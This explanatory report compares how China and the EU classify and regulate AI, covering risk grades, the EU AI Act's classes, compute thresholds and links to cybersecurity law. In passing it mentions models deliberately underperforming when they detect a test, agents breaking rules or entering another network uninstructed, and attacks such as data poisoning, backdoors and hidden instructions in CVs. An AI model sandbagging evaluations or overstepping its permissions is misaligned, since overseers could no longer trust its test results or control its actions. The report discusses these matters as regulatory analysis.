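China was grading computer systems long before it began to grade AI. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the multi-level protection scheme, which sorts networks and information systems into five levels. To set the level, an operator first identifies who or what would be harmed if the system were damaged, and then how badly. Harm to individuals and organisations alone puts a system at level 2 at most. Harm to public order or the public interest puts it at level 2, 3 or 4, and harm to national security puts it at level 3, 4 or 5.

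Operators must file systems at level 2 or above with the police. They must also have systems at level 3 or above tested at least once a year.

The Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. Companies that handle "important data", the class that matters most to them, must name a person responsible for its security, assess the risks regularly and send the results to the authorities. "Core data", the class above it, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests, and is subject to stricter control.

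TC260's proposed AI grades also run from 1 to 5, but they start from what an application does and reflect both the likelihood and the severity of each risk. The protection scheme for networks leaves out likelihood and grades systems as if the damage had already happened. This avoids having to estimate the odds of a rare disaster, but it puts well-defended and badly defended systems at the same starting level.

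The network scheme is also about damage to the system. In the worked example, the forty hospitals' assistant was rated level 4 because it might postpone an urgent appointment and the patient might die. It could do this while working as designed, without an intrusion or breakdown. Under the network scheme, its level would depend on what happened if someone disabled or corrupted it. Level 3 would be plausible if an outage across forty hospitals counted as serious harm to the public interest.

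Another difference is that TC260's AI grades have no consequences yet. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the draft as still in consultation. It gives the closing date as September 2027, and if the year is wrong, the error may be in the committee's own notice. According to China Briefing, the grades could later determine which applications need closer assessment, stricter filing or a licence.

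A fourth scale was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It is part of YD/T 7173, an industry standard for AI risk management that a state research academy wrote with 22 universities, institutes and companies, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026) in *推动AI强化安全治理能力*. Under the standard, companies grade each risk as low, medium, high or severe. A small financial loss or limited damage to an organisation's reputation is low, while a shutdown of its key business or a leak of its key data is severe. These examples concern harm to organisations, so a grade on this scale may be a poor measure of the danger to a patient.

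The Data Security Law links the two older schemes by requiring anyone who processes data over a network to build their data protection on the multi-level scheme. The main texts don't link the AI grades to either scheme in a comparable way. Article 20 and the government's May 2026 opinions on agents mention neither scheme, although the opinions call for tiered governance. GB/T 45654, the national standard for generative AI services, lists only one other document, a glossary of security terms, as indispensable to its application. A company therefore has to grade its network, its data and (once the draft is final) its AI application separately, and the same number on different scales isn't equivalent.

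### From poisoned data to a fine

Poisoned training data is an example of how a risk in the framework becomes a legal matter. Someone might publish hundreds of web pages that give a dangerously wrong dose for one brand of heart medicine, hoping a company will train its medical chatbot on them.

TC260 lists data poisoning among the inherent risks, but the entry only describes the problem. The tests and limits are in GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires the company to sample each source for illegal and unhealthy content and to keep records of what it collects. If the company buys data, it must review the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, and it can't use the data if the seller can't give any. It must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and deal with any it finds, for example by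 further training.

These checks could easily miss a page that gives the wrong dose of the heart medicine. The sampling rule looks for illegal or unhealthy content, but such a page looks like ordinary medical text, and an attacker may need to corrupt far less than the 5 percent that the rule tolerates. The backdoor inspection addresses the problem more directly, but the clause that requires it gives no method and no interval beyond "regularly". A CAC official told 央广网 that China still lacks routine professional testing in areas including this one.

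The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which are binding and have been in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and take effective steps to improve its quality, including its truthfulness and accuracy. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Regulators read this category broadly, so a medical chatbot open to the public would probably have to file. A tool used only by a hospital's own doctors would fall outside the measures because it is not offered to the public.

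GB/T 45654 is the standard that matters most at this stage. According to its introduction, the Standardization Administration of China issued it to support the filing, registration, testing and evaluation of generative AI services. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative AI models had been registered, China Briefing reports, and another 48 services were registered in March 2026. Outside firms reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan to prepare a filing.

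China's 2023 generative AI measures set no fines of their own. Regulators instead apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The company's fine therefore depends on what the poisoning did. If it opened a backdoor through which an attacker took a large number of patient records, and the company had neglected its security duties, the new maximum of 2 million yuan would apply. If it made the chatbot recommend a lethal dose, the Cybersecurity Law's fines for neglected network protection would be harder to apply, because the network kept running and no data leaked. A correction order or a suspension under the measures is then more likely, separate from any claim the patient's family might bring in court. The Cybersecurity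 Law is less suited to punishing the lethal recommendation, even though that is arguably the worse outcome.

### How a recommended standard becomes a yardstick

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so a company could in principle ignore it and meet the 2023 measures in some other way, but this would be risky. The measures require "effective" steps to improve training data, and officials need something to compare a company's steps with when judging whether they were effective. China Briefing describes recommended standards as the technical benchmark that regulators frequently use to judge compliance with binding laws. The standard lists oversight departments and outside evaluators among those who can use it as a reference.

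Most companies would presumably follow the standard, because it gives them figures to show the regulator, such as their pass rate on sampled outputs. A company that used its own method would have to persuade the regulator that the method was as good, probably while waiting to launch.

In the television interview carried by the news site 杭州网, Wen Yuheng applies similar reasoning to the framework. He says that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies even though it is not compulsory, and that following it can earn users' trust. However, the framework is much less precise than the standard. An official can count how many outputs fail a test, but would have trouble measuring whether a company had done enough about "deviation from expected behaviour".

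China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated sectors to include the AI grading standard in their tenders before any law requires it. A hospital group could then refuse to buy an AI assistant without a grade, and the supplier would have to get it graded or lose the sale.

The companies that must meet these standards also help to write them. The drafters of GB/T 45654 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities, the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Involving companies should make the tests workable, but it also gives large companies a say in how hard they are. Georgetown's translators of the standard doubt that the stricter requirements can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

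### The 2026 opinions on agents

The CAC issued the May 2026 opinions on AI agents jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the full translation by Geopolitechs, they call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision. The examples here apply them to a hospital's booking agent:

- **Decisions reserved for the user:** whether to consent to an operation.
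- **Decisions that need the user's authorisation:** moving an appointment to another day.
- **Decisions the agent can make alone:** when to send a reminder.

Even for the third kind, users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it. The opinions don't sort actual decisions into the three kinds. Geopolitechs lists some that still need sorting, including payments, deleting files, emails to customers, loan approvals and the control of industrial equipment.

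Geopolitechs calls the opinions a policy framework, which fits the text better than City News Service's description of them as regulations with mandatory duties for healthcare and public safety. Chinese ministries use "opinions" to set policy and direct officials' work, and much of this document consists of instructions to "explore", "study" or "support" something. It supports writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but doesn't contain them. Regulators are to decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries", which the document doesn't list, and to introduce filing, testing and recalls there in line with existing law.

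The opinions also contain no schedule of fines. The nearest thing to a sanction is a voluntary credit-rating system, which could lower companies' ratings for misusing the technology or hiding defects. So the opinions alone don't require the hospital to file its agent, at least until a regulator turns them into a rule. The hospital may already have to file under the 2023 measures if the agent talks to the public.

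The opinions are still a useful guide to what those rules may contain. They list data poisoning, privacy leaks and loss of operational control as risks, much as TC260's framework does. They also have a strong commercial purpose. More than half of the 38 items promote development, and the opinions list 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. The CAC's accompanying explanation links the opinions to a State Council target for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027.

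### Why a general AI law stalled

China seemed to be heading for a single AI law in 2023. That August, scholars on a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project published an unofficial model law, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 also listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. Caixin reports that the 2025 plan replaced that item with a looser promise to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development".

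Article 20, the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, was added late in the amendment process. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a legislative tracker, dates the first public consultation on the amendment to September 2022. Three years later, the draft submitted for its first reading contained nothing on AI, according to Caixin. Lawmakers and members of the public asked for an AI provision, and the version passed on 28 October 2025, about seven weeks after the first reading began, included one. This timing makes Article 20 look more like an addition to a bill already under way than a carefully planned substitute for an AI law.

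Zhang Yanlai considers adding AI clauses to existing laws more practical while a comprehensive law isn't ready. Regulators can use existing inspectors, filing systems and penalties. TC260 can also revise its framework every year and replace tests that turn out to be useless without going back to the legislature, whereas the Cybersecurity Law went more than eight years without an amendment. The approach also suits a government that wants AI agents in use quickly, a policy Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way".

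Regulating AI through the Cybersecurity Law also suits the CAC. The party office that shares the CAC's staff and leadership was one of the amendment's two main drafters, and the CAC also guides TC260's work on the framework and receives the filings. A general AI law could have required a new division of powers among ministries. Negotiating that would have been difficult, though none of these sources gives it as the reason the law stalled.

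The drawbacks come partly from using cybersecurity methods on systems they were not designed for. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) argues that AI risks arise in more varied and complex places than older network and data risks, that they are harder to test for, and that traditional management adapts to them poorly. The academy led the work on the new industry standard, so it has an interest in saying one is needed. The example of the wrong dose of heart medicine still supports its argument, because the protection scheme for networks barely addresses systems that do harm while working normally.

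Better standards could close some of that gap, for instance by including a proper test for poisoned medical data. But they can't determine who must compensate the patient, or who is responsible when an agent breaks into another hospital's network without being instructed to. Courts can try to answer these questions case by case under the Civil Code, but only the legislature could create a new general rule on liability.

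## How does the EU AI Act classify systems and models?

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is the finished product that people use, such as a tool that screens CVs, and a model is the AI component inside it. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems based on the risks they pose and models based on their capabilities.

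A system's class depends mostly on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while similar software that ranks holiday photos is not. A model's class depends on how powerful it is, whatever people do with it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified only systems, and the Parliament and the Council of member states added a chapter on models during the negotiations.

### Sorting systems by use

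| Class | Example | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practice | Inferring employees' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use the system for this, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk, through the product route | Software that controls a surgical robot | The maker must meet the Act's requirements as part of the product's safety assessment |
| High-risk, through the listed-use route | A tool that ranks job applicants | The maker and the employer both have duties |
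| Transparency duties | A hospital's chatbot | Patients must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost no specific duties |

The classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also make clear that it is a machine.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments formally titled the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced two prohibitions that began to apply on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system designed to produce such material, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. An image generator's classification can therefore depend on its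 safeguards as well as its purpose.

An AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes. For the product route, *Article 6* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended text) requires the system to be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third party to assess the product.

The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only helps users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that limits a hospital scanner's radiation dose would still count, but software that rearranges its menus would not. AI in machinery will mostly follow the EU's separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028.

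The listed-use route to high-risk classification covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area includes only specific uses, so software is not high-risk merely because a school uses it.

### Classifying a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and shows recruiters the five best candidates. The company has to apply several tests to classify the tool under the EU AI Act.

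Classifying a tool under the EU AI Act starts with determining whether it is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A tool that learned from past hiring decisions qualifies, but a filter that follows a human-written rule to reject applicants without a driving licence probably doesn't.

Ranking CVs is not a prohibited practice, but a video interview system that inferred nervousness from candidates' faces could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. The CV-ranking tool is not part of a regulated product, so the product route doesn't apply. The listed-use route applies because the employment entry (also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

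The company's last hope is an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies if the system does one of four things:

- carries out a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
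- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The company's tool is high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even where they can override it. The company might argue that the tool only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, but the European Commission rejects this argument in its published hiring examples.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A ranking tool does something close to this, so the company would probably lose on this ground too.

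The Commission's other hiring examples give a good idea of where the limits are:

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives applicants a risk score from background checks | Yes | It profiles them and influences who advances |
| Targets job advertisements at particular users | Yes | It affects who learns about the vacancy |
| Sorts information from CVs into a searchable database | No | Narrow task |
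| Confirms a lawyer's bar membership | No | Narrow task |
| Looks for bias in past, anonymised hiring decisions | No | It examines decisions that people have already made |
| Helps an applicant rewrite a CV | No | The applicant controls it, outside the recruitment process |

The difference between the database and the ranking tool is sometimes small. If recruiters search the database for "ten years' experience" and the software puts the closest matches first, it is ranking people. A product update that adds this sorting could therefore move a tool into the high-risk class, even if its name and customers stay the same.

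The company decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the tool, give that document to the authorities on request and register the tool in an EU database. The Omnibus kept registration but shortened the form. The public can still see which exemption the company relies on, but the form no longer includes a summary of the company's reasons.

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for official guidance on these questions, publishing its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation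 of the Act.

A high-risk tool that ranks job applicants must have a risk-management system, suitable training data, logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. An employer that uses the tool must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used.

An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs can become its legal provider and take on the maker's duties, because the Act classifies a system by its purpose, and this purpose is high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers were not to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many makers will presumably put that statement in their terms, which would leave employers with duties they are poorly equipped to meet.

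### The postponed dates

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months and the duties for products by a year.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
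| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as CV ranking |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus explains the delay on the grounds that technical standards and guidance were not ready and many member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Starting on time would have required companies to prove compliance before they had standards to follow.

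The postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could therefore launch its ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Few companies leave AI software unchanged for long, though, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on how authorities interpret "significant". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

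### Sorting models by capability

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, some of which are relaxed for open-source models. The most capable models are also classified as models "with systemic risk" and face stricter rules.

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced in Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on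 the models.

Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This makes the class relative, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026.

Comparing models directly is difficult, so the Act also uses training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb estimates the total from the number of parameters, or weights, and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training:

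training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Training compute is counted cumulatively, so further training can also put a model over the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

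The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

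### What the Code of Practice adds

Membership of the systemic-risk class doesn't identify what might go wrong. That is the job of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter of the voluntary code that deals with these models. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model helps someone to make or use one.
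- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model makes attacks easier, larger or more effective.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through deception or targeted persuasion.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These might include major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to elections. The four named risks are therefore a minimum, and they are the easiest for the Commission to check because a developer can't decide that they don't apply.

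To identify risks, developers examine the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, given factors such as its access to tools and the amount of human oversight. CSET (2025), Georgetown University's technology policy centre, gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity.

All three matter when assessing the risk of a cyber-attack. Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The danger is limited if it refuses harmful requests and runs on a computer with no outside connection. It is much greater if the model tends to break rules to finish a task, has internet access and works without anyone checking its actions. Testing capability alone would miss most of this difference.

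Developers then write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They compare the results with risk tiers they set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that none of their models has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

This is a form of risk grading, but each company writes its own scale. CSET points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, although setting the tiers beforehand makes it harder to move the limit just before a launch. Two companies could get similar test results from similar models and still reach different decisions.

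### Do the use classes measure risk?

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the full text). But a company that checks the list of high-risk uses doesn't calculate either the probability or the severity. Critics can fairly object that the Act sorts systems by subject but labels the classes as levels of risk.

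The hospital assistant would probably not be high-risk under the EU Act, although it is level 4 out of 5 under China's draft standard because a delayed appointment could be fatal. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not booking appointments, and booking software is not normally a medical device. A tool that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, even if it were used only to fill one weekend job in a bakery.

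Defenders of the list can reply that legislators considered likelihood and severity when they wrote it. The Commission can add a use within the eight areas only if it is at least as risky as those already listed, taking into account the probability and severity of harm, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. Assessing risk once for a whole category also stops a company from lowering its own risk grade by estimating a low likelihood of harm, as it could under China's draft.

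The argument is strongest for uses such as hiring, where one unfair decision may look minor but the same software can reject thousands of people. It is weaker for systems that the list leaves out. The makers of listed high-risk systems must estimate the risks in detail as part of their risk management, but the maker of the hospital assistant would not have to.

Classification under the Act's list is less predictable than it looks. In the appliedAI study, the class of 40 percent of systems was unclear. The Commission's examples should help with hiring software, but they can't cover every product, and the exemption still requires a judgement about risk that the list was supposed to settle.

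### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is only loosely related to how much harm the model could do. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and that computation doesn't count as training. A model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore be more dangerous than an older one above it.

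The threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. CSET lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in the systemic-risk class. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while the advance of the frontier is a reason to raise it. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the text as amended in July 2026.

The drafters knew that compute was an imperfect measure. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation, describes the compute threshold as an initial one that should change with technology and be supplemented by benchmarks. The law also lets a developer argue that a harmless model above the threshold should leave the class, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below it.

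Developers can also estimate compute before training ends, so the Commission can learn about a powerful model before anyone uses it. Capability tests come later, and some models have deliberately done worse when they detected a test. Compute is a reasonably good signal that a model needs close examination, but it shouldn't replace that examination.

Designation is a limited safeguard because the Commission first has to notice the model, and because only general-purpose models can be designated. A small model built solely to design proteins could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would stay outside the systemic-risk class however well it performed, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

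## How do the EU's AI classes connect to its cybersecurity laws?

The AI Act imposes cybersecurity duties on two of its classes, high-risk systems (Article 15) and general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55). Neither article goes into detail on ordinary computer security, such as passwords and updates. The Cyber Resilience Act provides much of that detail and applies to most hardware and software, whatever its AI class. The NIS 2 Directive adds duties for many organisations that use AI.

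### Attacks on a high-risk system

A high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A tool that ranks job applicants is accurate if it picks out the suitable ones, and the company must state its accuracy in the instructions. The tool is robust if it copes with errors and oddities, such as a two-column CV. It is secure if outsiders can't exploit its weaknesses to change its use, results or performance.

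Article 15 also names attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, the company must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

| Attack | What it could mean for the CV tool |
| --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Someone alters the past hiring records that the tool learns from |
| Model poisoning | The ready-made language model inside the tool contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant hides text in a CV that makes the tool rank it first |
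| Confidentiality attacks | A user questions the tool until it reveals another applicant's details |
| Model flaws | An attacker exploits a weakness in the model itself |

The article sets no specific threshold for any of these. The measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a company can't tell from the law how many hidden instructions its tool must resist.

Article 15 of the AI Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by whether an attacker caused the problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker caused them. For example, a two-column layout and a hidden instruction might both push an applicant to the top of the list, but Article 15 treats the first as a robustness problem and the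 second as a cybersecurity problem. This matters because compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not with its robustness requirements.

The security problem grows if the tool is an agent that also books interviews and sends rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls for limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the language model, as did the Huxiu commentary on China's framework. For the CV tool, that could mean a mail server that blocks the agent from sending more than one message without a recruiter's approval, even if a hidden line in a CV instructs the model to send more.

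### Protecting the weights of the most capable models

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Much of this aims to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards from the copy, as users can with an open model. The Act's explanatory text also mentions accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

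The European Commission's code of practice turns this into more specific commitments. Developers that sign it must name the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They must choose protections to match, such as encrypting stored weights and limiting who can access them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible as far as theft is concerned, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

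If the CV company builds its tool on another company's frontier model, the model's developer must protect the weights under Article 55, and the CV company must protect the finished tool under Article 15. Even if the weights are secure, the model can still follow instructions hidden in a CV.

### One CV tool under two laws

The link between Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to a high-risk system that is also a "product with digital elements". The company's CV tool is both if it is sold as a program that employers install on their own networked computers.

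A website that ranks CVs, with nothing to install, is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't regulate online services in general. But the Act does cover remote processing that a product depends on. If an installed program sends each CV to the company's servers for ranking, the Act covers the ranking done there too. In *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation*, Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) think this leaves the scope of an assessment unclear.

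Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets three conditions. The CV tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

1. the tool itself meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, for example on access control and secure default settings;
2. the company's processes for finding and repairing vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements;
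3. the company's EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a product complies with the law, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition is easy to miss, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) omits it from its summary of the rule. If it didn't apply, a company could claim to have met Article 15 by fixing its passwords and updates, without ever testing the tool against hidden text or poisoned data. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page, which reproduces the AI Act's explanation of the link, also addresses this gap by stating that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts to interfere with the AI system.

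The company can do this in one document, because the Cyber Resilience Act allows its cybersecurity risk assessment to form part of the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. Taylor Wessing points out that the Cyber Resilience Act also clarifies the AI Act by giving technical content to the term "cybersecurity", which the AI Act leaves open.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The stated purpose was to make the rule more visible, and the relationship between the two laws did not change.

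The arrangement doesn't cover accuracy or robustness. A table by Canavese and colleagues goes too far in equating compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act with compliance with the AI Act. The CV tool could meet every security requirement and still rank the best nurses last because it learned from poor hiring decisions.

The Cyber Resilience Act, in turn, adds duties that the company wouldn't have under Article 15 alone:

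- It must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.
- Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.
- The company must check components from other suppliers, including open-source ones, so that they don't weaken the product.
- Customers must be able to report vulnerabilities by some means other than an automated tool, so a chatbot alone won't do.

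The two sets of duties start within days of each other in December 2027, so a company that plans to rely on the link has to prepare for both laws at once.

### Who checks the tool

A product that falls under both laws normally goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment, in which the company shows that its product meets the requirements. For a hiring tool, the company does this assessment itself. It examines the system and documents, signs the declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to test whether hidden text can fool the tool.

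Some products get a stricter check. The Cyber Resilience Act lists "important" and "critical" products, chosen because a security failure in them could harm other systems or users. For example, software that manages a telephone network is an "important" product. If it uses AI to keep emergency calls running, it is probably also high-risk under the AI Act, as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The AI Act alone would let the maker check the software internally.

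The maker of such a product therefore follows the Cyber Resilience Act's assessment procedure for cybersecurity and the AI Act's procedure for everything else. The Cyber Resilience Act's procedure requires an outside assessor unless the maker has applied recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate, and the most sensitive products always need one. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 78* page reproduces the legislators' reason for this exception, which was to avoid reducing the level of assurance for critical products. Without it, a maker could have avoided an outside cybersecurity assessment by adding high-risk AI to a product.

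The CV tool doesn't become an important product just because it contains one. For example, web browsers are on the list of important products, but a hiring program with a small built-in browser still goes through the internal check.

### NIS 2 and the organisations that use AI

NIS 2 covers an AI system through the organisation that uses it, as with the hospital's rented chatbot, and does not sort AI into classes. A large hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses must also include that tool in its security planning.

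Canavese and colleagues use a power plant as an example. The operator is an "essential entity", the stricter of the NIS2 Directive's two classes, so authorities can audit and inspect it even if no incident has occurred. The AI that balances load on the grid is high-risk under the AI Act. The plant's routers and controllers fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes each manufacturer responsible for its own product. The operator must make sure all of these parts are secure together.

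This division matters because a secure product can become insecure after it leaves the maker. The CV company might ship its tool with tight access controls, and the hospital might then give every employee an administrator's account. Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly cover what the maker does, but regulators can use NIS 2 to address the hospital's poor access controls.

Software that counts as a medical device is exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act because it has its own product law, so the maker of an AI tool that reads scans can't use the Article 12 link. The servers and tablets used with the tool may still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. A hospital could then have equipment covered by different security rules on the same network.

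The July 2026 amendments may simplify the rules for medical software. The Commission can limit specific requirements for high-risk AI, including those in Article 15, where a listed product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

### Certificates and unfinished standards

A certificate is another way to show that a high-risk system is secure. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for voluntary security certificates with three levels of assurance: basic, substantial and high. Companies can assess themselves only at the basic level.

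Under the AI Act, an AI system with a suitable certificate is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers. If the certificate covered the CV tool's encryption but not its response to hidden text, the company would still have to show that the tool meets the requirements on hidden text. Certificates can also help show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and NIS 2 lets member states require important organisations to buy certified products. One certificate could therefore help the CV company comply with two product laws and sell its tool to a hospital.

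Certification options are limited for now. The main scheme in operation, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for testing security products that predates today's AI. A scheme for cloud services was still a draft when Canavese and colleagues wrote. They warn that certification can take longer than a product's development cycle, which is a serious problem for AI software that changes every few weeks. The European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, partly to finish new schemes faster.

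Technical standards would help more companies, because following one costs less than getting a certificate. The relevant standard for Article 15, prEN 18282, covers AI cybersecurity. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies had agreed to skip a step for the most delayed drafts and were aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

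The draft standard may already be out of date on attacks. Nannini and colleagues note that two major surveys of threats to AI agents appeared too late for its drafters to use. But the draft was confidential, so they inferred from Article 15 what the standard will probably require.

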